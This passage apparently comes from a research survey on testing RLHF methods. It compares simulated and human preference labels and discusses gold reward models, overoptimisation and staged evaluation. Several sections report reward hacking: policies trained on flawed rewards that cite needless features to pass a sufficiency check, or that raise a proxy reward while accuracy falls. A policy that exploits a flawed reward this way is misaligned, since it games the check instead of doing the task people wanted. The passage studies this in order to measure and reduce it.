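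The baseline, offline RLHF, collects all its labels on responses from the starting policy, then fits a reward model and trains the policy against it. The new algorithm updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. To choose which responses to compare, it samples 16 for each prompt, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model predict the simulator's choice for every pair. The algorithm then sends the simulator the pair for which these predictions differ most. When the task was to name the sentiment of a sentence, it selected the pair "positive" and "Neutral" rather than the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", because comparing the latter two would have added almost no information.

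With fewer than 20,000 labels, this algorithm matched the win rate of offline RLHF with 200,000. The win rate is the simulator's average probability of preferring the trained policy's response to the starting policy's on 1,000 new prompts. The tenfold reduction in labels comes from the whole algorithm, including frequent updates and a small bonus that keeps training stable, not just from the choice of pairs.

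Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would achieve what takes offline RLHF a billion. They fitted the curve $1 - \tfrac12 (n/a)^{-b}$ to the win rates, where $n$ is the number of labels. For offline RLHF, the projection extends to 5,000 times the size of the largest dataset they tested. If the curve still passed through the result at 200,000 labels but the true $b$ were 10% smaller than the fitted one, offline RLHF would need 2.6 billion labels instead of a billion. Simulated labels require only computing time, and a run with a million of them would be more convincing than the projection.

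They argue that the simulator should be much larger than the policy. People's choices may be more complex than any language model's behaviour, so an algorithm that works with a more complex simulator is more likely to work with people. Coste and colleagues give a similar reason for using a gold model several times larger than their proxies. Using a large gold model deliberately violates the theory's realizability assumption, because a small proxy probably can't reproduce its rewards.

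This is a good reason to avoid a gold model that the proxy could copy. But a larger model isn't necessarily wrong in the same ways as people, and it still follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, which people may not. The authors also used the simulator to develop the algorithms by trial and error, and those trials don't count towards the 20,000 labels.

### When the gold model is wrong

The main objection to all these experiments is that a gold model is itself a learned reward model. Suppose it overrates long answers and the proxy has the same fault. As the policy's answers get longer, both scores rise and the benchmark shows no overoptimisation, even if readers would like the answers less. Gao and colleagues, whose models all came from the GPT-3 family, warned in 2022 that their results might not carry over to real settings because of correlations between reward models.

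Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, show how hard it is to rule this out. Their gold model was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, fitted to pairs of Reddit stories labelled by which one got more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They used its labels to train smaller Qwen3 models as judges, some of which gave a verdict directly while others reasoned first. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories. However, policies trained with the direct judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight settings.

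The gold model also gives direct verdicts. Raychev and colleagues point out that fine-tuned judges may fall back on their original models' preferences on unfamiliar text. If the gold model and the direct judges share such preferences, the gold model would favour policies trained by those judges. To check, the researchers had a different judge compare 80 pairs of stories, and it preferred the direct judges' policies in 42 (52.5%). The 95% confidence interval, 42% to 63%, is consistent with either no advantage or a considerable one. The new judge was also a Qwen3 model, so it may share the same preferences.

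The stories give another reason for doubt. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained by a direct judge began with the same line, yet the gold model rated them highly. A gold model that scores each response separately can't penalise repetition across prompts.

Shared errors are less likely if the gold model and the proxies come from different families, as Aouad and colleagues arranged with Llama and Qwen3, but models from different companies may still have been trained on much of the same text. A designer can also repeat the evaluation with a second judge. Shang and colleagues found similar trends when they replaced ArmoRM with another reward model and when they used a GPT model to judge win rates. The same check works for an overoptimisation curve if the policies are also scored with a reward model from a third family that was not used for labelling. If that model's scores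 start to fall while the gold reward is still rising, the gold reward is suspect.

### Rewards checked by a program

The strongest reply is to choose a task in which a program can compute the true reward. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) had language models explain the decisions of access rules. Each set of rules allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can list every decision. It can also find every minimal sufficient reason, which is a set of features that settles the decision regardless of the others but would not if any feature were removed from it.

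Another program extracts the features that an explanation cites. Precision ($P$) is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and recall ($R$) is how completely the explanation covers one such reason. The true reward is $2PR/(P+R)$ minus penalties for a wrong decision or excessive length.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on this reward and on several flawed versions of it. One flawed version rewarded the model only for citing features that were sufficient to settle the decision. Another measured only recall, and a third checked only whether the model named the right decision. They scored every policy with the exact reward on 96 test cases.

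No explanation can score above 1, and a short one that gives the right decision and cites exactly one minimal sufficient reason scores 1. The optimum is therefore known without a search, and subtracting each policy's true reward from 1 gives its exact plain regret on these cases:

| Training reward | Final score on that reward | True reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 0.731 | 0.269 |
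| Exact reward | 0.871 | 0.871 | 0.129 |
| Right decision only | 1.000 | 0.714 | 0.286 |
| Recall only | 0.974 | 0.692 | 0.308 |
| Sufficiency | 0.940 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

The policies trained on sufficiency and recall learned to cite too many features. One explanation listed eight features when three decided the case. If only those three count, the explanation has a precision of 0.375, a recall of 1 and a true reward of at most 0.55, but it still passes the sufficiency check. The policy trained on right decisions failed because its responses all got the same reward. It already named the right decision nearly every time, so it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

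In ten further runs with other models and software, training on sufficiency always gave a lower true reward than training on the exact reward, though the size of the loss varied. The experiments cover one kind of task and use hand-written flawed rewards. To turn this setup into a preference benchmark, a designer would label pairs of explanations with the exact reward and fit a proxy to the labels.

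*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions with known answers, which allow a similar check. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. The recorded KL distance at step 45 was 0.007. If measured over whole responses, a distance that small would keep accuracy within about 6 percentage points of the reference policy's, so the recorded value is probably an average per token. Papers should state whether they report KL per response or per token, because the two can differ by a factor of several hundred.

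Programs can also check whether a response follows instructions such as "start with a verb". Shang and colleagues trained a model to satisfy two such constraints at once. When one was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, and giving credit only for satisfying both could work better.

Code is the most familiar example, because programs can test it. *CodeScaler* (2026) derives preference data from verified coding problems and fits a reward model to it. On two synthetic datasets, policies trained with this model scored 0.6 to 2.2 points higher on coding benchmarks than policies trained directly on test results. But tests can miss mistakes. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a finding that the tests for 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, accept an incorrect solution. An exact reward therefore needs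 a checker that covers everything the task requires, which is possible for access rules but not for judging whether a story is good.

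## Comparison with real human preference data

Simulated labels cost much less than human labels and make regret measurable. However, they contain only the errors and goals that the designer thought of, whereas human labels reflect those of real people.

| | Simulated labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and speed | Almost free and immediate | Hours of people's time for each run |
| Repeatability | The same program and random seed give the same labels | People may answer differently the next time |
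| Best policy | Known if the environment is small enough to solve | Unknown |
| Noise | The designer sets its amount and pattern | The designer can only estimate or reduce it |
| Errors | Imitations of human errors | Real errors |
| Disagreement | Absent unless the designer simulates several labellers | Present |
| Goals | Only what a program can score | Anything that people recognise when they see it |

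Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, asked people for only 40 or 48 comparisons per run, but each trial still took 1 to 1.5 hours. A hundred repetitions would take 100 to 150 hours. Other researchers can reuse published human labels, but only for methods that learn from fixed pairs, because a method that selects its own pairs will soon select some that nobody has labelled.

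*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites earlier work that puts disagreement between human labellers at around 25%. If two labellers make mistakes independently and at the same rate, this implies a lower error rate of about 15% for each. Coste and colleagues simulated a 25% error rate, at which two such labellers would disagree on 37.5% of pairs, so their simulated labels may have been noisier than real people's.

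### How often researchers test with people

Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues attribute the frequent use of synthetic feedback to the cost and complexity of user studies. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 papers on preference learning from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half tested their method on anyone other than the authors. Of those that did, 41% (at most nine studies) included non-experts. None reported enough about the participants' gender, ethnicity and education to show which groups the results might apply to.

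Muslimani and Taylor then tested their own method, SDP, with 16 participants, 12 of whom had a background in AI. Before asking for any labels, SDP collects 50,000 steps of random behaviour and trains the reward model to give them the lowest possible reward. With a simulated teacher, adding SDP to existing algorithms significantly improved learning in 23 of 36 comparisons and never significantly harmed it.

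The human tests used two tasks, swinging up a pendulum (7 participants) and swinging up a pole on a moving cart (12 participants). In both, SDP did significantly better than PEBBLE in final return or in learning speed. In the cart task, it did about as well with people as with the simulated teacher. This supports the simulated results, but only for easy tasks, because Muslimani and Taylor chose tasks that need few labels. They also found no significant differences between demographic groups, but with 16 people they could have detected only very large ones.

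### Similar returns from different labels

Human and simulated feedback can lead to similar policies even when people differ widely in how they judge behaviour. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, asked eight participants to rate clips of behaviour instead of comparing pairs. Each participant worked on one or both of two tasks, a robot arm reaching for a target and the one-legged Hopper, and gave 100 ratings per task. People chose their own scales, which had between 4 and 12 levels, and often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns. The policies trained on their ratings still performed nearly as well as those trained on simulated ratings.

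The method may work well despite these differences because it uses only the order of the ratings, so the number of levels matters little. Kharyal and colleagues also trained separate reward models for each participant, whereas pooling the labels would have required fitting one model to different people's opinions.

In their early Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues pooled labels from several contractors. On most games, human labels worked as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the contractors made mistakes, disagreed with each other and worked at uneven rates, which concentrated the labels on a few stages of training. In Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

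Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, made a much larger comparison, with 2,033 people. A simulated two-legged robot had to stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority answer became the label. Each policy learned from 1,000 labels, collected in ten rounds, and then trained for another 310,000 steps without new labels. The table shows the policies' average returns during training, divided by those of a policy trained on the true reward.

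| Task | Until the last round: people | Until the last round: simulated | After the last round: people | After the last round: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people give less useful guidance once the behaviour is close to the goal. But the gap opened when the labels stopped, which suggests another possible cause. The reward model no longer changed, so the policy had 310,000 steps to exploit its errors, and the reward model trained on human labels may have had more errors. An experiment that kept collecting labels would help distinguish these explanations.

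In the first round, human labellers and the simulated teacher labelled the same pairs, and their labels matched on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. After a short period of training, policies trained on human labels scored higher than those trained on simulated labels, with 0.66 against 0.54 for standing, 0.87 against 0.69 for walking and 1.01 against 0.96 for running. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the higher scores to ties, which the human labellers often declared and the simulated teacher never did. Relabelling the same pairs with a teacher that declares ties, such as B-Pref's Equal, could test this explanation.

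Removing disputed pairs did not reliably improve scores. Reward models trained on the 100 pairs with the most agreement led to scores of 0.55 for standing and 0.56 for walking, well below the 0.66 and 0.87 from randomly chosen pairs. Only running improved, rising slightly from 1.01 to 1.08.

Each human label in this study was a majority vote of 50 people, which is probably much more reliable than the single judgement that most projects can afford. The crowd received a description of each task rather than its reward function, so some mismatches may reflect a different idea of the task. When people trained a policy to walk, it ran instead, with both feet leaving the ground. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues show in *Residual Reward Models* (2025) that the standard reward for this task doesn't penalise exceeding the target speed, so the score would not reveal the problem.

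### Does the ranking of algorithms change?

A designer who uses simulated labels to choose between algorithms needs the ranking to hold with human labels, even if the scores change. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) provide data on this for offline control in *Uni-RLHF*. They collected labels from a script and from about 100 crowd workers for behaviour in D4RL and other collections, then trained policies with three offline algorithms. Their reward models were either plain neural networks or transformers, which can give more weight to key moments in a clip. The table shows average scores on nine locomotion datasets, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

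| Algorithm | Plain network: script | Plain network: crowd | Transformer: script | Transformer: crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 73.7 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| TD3BC | 74.8 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 71.8 |
| CQL | 50.9 | 50.1 | 52.1 | 55.7 |

Whether IQL or TD3BC scores higher depends on who labelled the data, but crowd labels don't consistently favour either one. With the plain network, TD3BC leads by 1 point on synthetic labels but trails by 21 on crowd labels. With the transformer, it trails by 7 points on synthetic labels and leads by 3 on crowd labels. In the maze and robot-hand tasks, IQL has the highest average score, followed by CQL and then TD3BC, with both kinds of label and both reward models.

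These reversals are weak evidence, because each score averages only three seeds. Shin and colleagues also found that a useless reward did almost as well as the true one on some of the locomotion datasets, and Yuan and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include a useless reward as a control. Still, an experimenter who had only scripted labels would have had no reason to expect that TD3BC might score 23 points lower with crowdsourced ones.

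Crowd labels sometimes gave better results than scripted labels. In a left-turn driving task, policies trained on crowd labels succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 52% for scripted labels and 53% for the hand-written reward. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the scripted labels are myopic, while people judge a clip with the whole task in mind. This fits Knox and colleagues' argument that people judge both the decisions made in a clip and the rewards collected in it.

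To get clean labels, Yuan and colleagues also showed workers five examples with explanations from experts, and discarded labels from workers who did poorly on pairs that experts had already labelled. In the left-turn task, agreement with the experts reached 98%. These steps are good practice for training a policy, but they remove some of the disagreement that a human test is supposed to include.

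### When people reject the written reward

Cao and colleagues developed a method that starts from a simple hand-written reward and learns a correction to it from preference labels. They asked five volunteers for 400 comparisons of a robot arm opening a window. The method learned faster than PEBBLE from the volunteers' labels, as it had from a simulated teacher's labels on other tasks.

Labellers could see each clip's true return on screen as a guide for close cases. Even so, Cao and colleagues report that in comparisons like one they illustrate, most labellers preferred the clip with the lower return, because a movement can score well and still look clumsy or indirect. They don't report how often this happened, so the finding can't be used to calculate an error rate. Showing the returns may also have made such choices rarer.

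In a synthetic benchmark, these labels would count as errors, and a policy that moved the way people wanted would have higher regret than one that moved clumsily but earned more reward. The regret would be exact, but it would be measured against a reward function that doesn't match people's preferences.

Some goals, such as making a simulated humanoid jump like a person, have no written reward. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested this goal with a method in which a language model writes six reward functions, a program trains a policy on each, and a person picks the best and worst of the resulting videos. The language model then writes six new functions, and the cycle repeats. Without feedback, the humanoid usually began its jump by lifting one leg, which would satisfy a simple measure such as height off the ground. A volunteer selected early attempts that used both legs, even one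 that never left the ground, and the final policy bent both legs before jumping.

Seventeen of 20 other people then preferred this jump to the best one produced without feedback. If the two jumps were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.3% of the time. However, all 20 people judged the same two videos, so the result doesn't show that the method would usually produce better jumps.

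Yu and colleagues also ran their method on five tasks with known scores, once with volunteers picking the videos and once with a script. Human choices produced 67% of the script's improvement over no feedback on a four-legged robot called Ant, 34% on a robot-hand task and 9% on a humanoid running task. On a quadcopter task, they did slightly better than the script. These percentages are rough because each score is the best of five runs. The raw scores look close, for instance 11.1 with human choices and 12.0 with the script on Ant, which is why a comparison of label sources needs a control without labels.

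Human tests also depend on whether people can judge the behavior from what they are shown. Yu and colleagues left out a task in which a robot dog follows random commands, because viewers couldn't tell from the videos whether it was obeying. A script with access to the commands can label such a task easily.

### Changing how people label

So far, the designer has adapted the simulated teacher to people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried the reverse, changing how people label so that they follow the rule the algorithm assumes. Their participants compared routes in a delivery gridworld like the one that produced the earlier set of 1,812 preferences. The experiments targeted either the summed-reward rule or the regret-based preference model, and used three interventions:

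- **Showing the numbers.** The screen displayed each segment's total reward or its regret. This requires the true reward function, so it only shows how far people can be influenced.
- **Training.** People learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised using it to choose.
- **Changing the question.** Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", people saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

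In each case, a control group provided labels without the intervention. The table shows whether the intervention brought labels closer to the target rule and whether rewards learned from those labels led to near-optimal policies more often.

| Intervention | People per group | Summed-reward rule: labels | Summed-reward rule: learned rewards | Regret-based model: labels | Regret-based model: learned rewards |
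|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 39–43 | Closer | Better | Closer | Better |
| Training on the same task | 10 | Closer | Worse | Closer | Better |
| Training, then a new task | 10 | Closer | Better | No clear change | Better |
| Changing the question | 9 | Slightly closer | Better | No significant change | Better |

Training people to follow the summed-reward rule moved their labels towards it but made the learned rewards worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the rule, which does not always identify the reward, as the delivery van example showed. Closer agreement with the assumed rule is therefore not enough if the rule leaves out information needed to learn a good policy.

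Calculating regret was also tiring. People who learned to do it and then switched to a new task reported more trouble concentrating, and their labels did not move towards the regret-based model. Their labels may have had less room to improve, because even the control group followed that model fairly closely.

In a version of the gridworld with random tunnels, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" so that they would consider both the rewards on the path and the value of where it ended. This question significantly shifted their labels towards the regret-based model.

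The evidence for the smaller effects is weaker than the reported significance suggests. The tests compare individual labels, but each person in the training and question experiments gave about 50, and labels from the same person are not independent. Resampling whole participants would give a more reliable interval.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected their preferences, and simple interventions changed those beliefs. Researchers who publish human labels should therefore also publish the exact question, the instructions and what the labellers knew about the agent.

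### Teaching people a known reward

The delivery experiments combine features of synthetic and human tests. Participants label segments according to a reward function that the researchers chose and taught them, and the learner receives only the labels. The labels therefore contain real human errors, but the researchers can still compute the learned policy's exact regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call a policy near-optimal if its normalised return is above 0.9, which means its regret is less than a tenth of a random policy's.

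This design can measure how much regret real label errors cause. The designer trains the same learner on human labels and on simulated labels for the same pairs, with the same share of wrong labels in both sets. Any consistent difference in regret must then come from which labels are wrong. The designer can also use the human labels to measure how the error rate depends on the reward difference, fit a simulated teacher to that relationship, and use it to label many new instances.

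The design can't test whether a method learns what people want, because the participants apply the designer's reward rather than their own. It also excludes disagreement about goals, so if two participants judge the same pair differently, at least one of them misapplied the reward or couldn't tell which option was better.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also removed participants who failed a test of understanding or attention, which excludes some real errors and probably leaves labels that are more careful than usual. A wrong label could mean that the person forgot the reward or that they judged the segment badly. Asking participants afterwards for the value of each object would help distinguish the two.

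Finally, the task must be simple enough for a program to solve and for a person to learn in one session. This excludes most chatbot conversations. The access rules from the previous section might be a suitable language task.

### Combining the methods

Synthetic tests are best for finding faults, and human tests for checking that a method works outside the simulation. A designer can run them in order of cost:

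1. **Synthetic instances that meet the assumptions.** Run the method with exact label probabilities, then with sampled labels, and include the controls with useless rewards. Stop if regret stays clearly above zero with exact probabilities, or exceeds a proven bound more often than the theorem allows. If a constant reward works almost as well as the true one, replace the task.
2. **Simulated errors.** Use several error rates and at least two error patterns, and add regret-based labels if the environment is small enough to solve. Stop if a simpler method does as well at realistic error rates, or if the advantage appears with only one error pattern.
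3. **People who have learned a known reward.** Compare their labels with simulated ones for the same pairs. Stop if the human labels lead to clearly higher regret at the same error rate, because the simulated teacher then lacks some harmful kind of error. Add that kind of error to the teacher and repeat the second stage.
4. **Human labels for the real goal.** Compare the method with a simpler one, and let people who did not provide labels judge the resulting policies. Stop if labellers can't see what matters in the clips, or if the method's advantage disappears.

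The error rates in the second stage should include values around 15%, the rate implied by 25% disagreement. In a button-pressing task, one version of Cao and colleagues' method succeeded 99% of the time when 10% of the labels were wrong, but only 46% of the time when 15% were wrong. If the tests had stopped at 10%, the method would have seemed almost unaffected by wrong labels.

For language models, a gold reward model fitted to human choices can replace the written reward in the first two stages, but the designer then has to use one of the substitutes for regret described earlier.

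If a method were tested on human labels straight away, its failures would be hard to explain. The cause could be the labels, the reward model, the policy training or the task, and without a known reward the designer can't measure how much each one adds to the regret. If the method has already passed the earlier stages, there are fewer possible causes to check.

The designer should choose the number of participants, the measure of success and the comparison method before the final stage. If every participant labels for both methods, 10 people give an 80% chance of detecting an average advantage as large as the standard deviation of the participants' differences between methods. Detecting an advantage half that size with the same probability takes 34 people, more than most of the studies above had in any one comparison. If the result is inconclusive, the designer can recruit a new, larger group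 or limit the claim to simulated labels.
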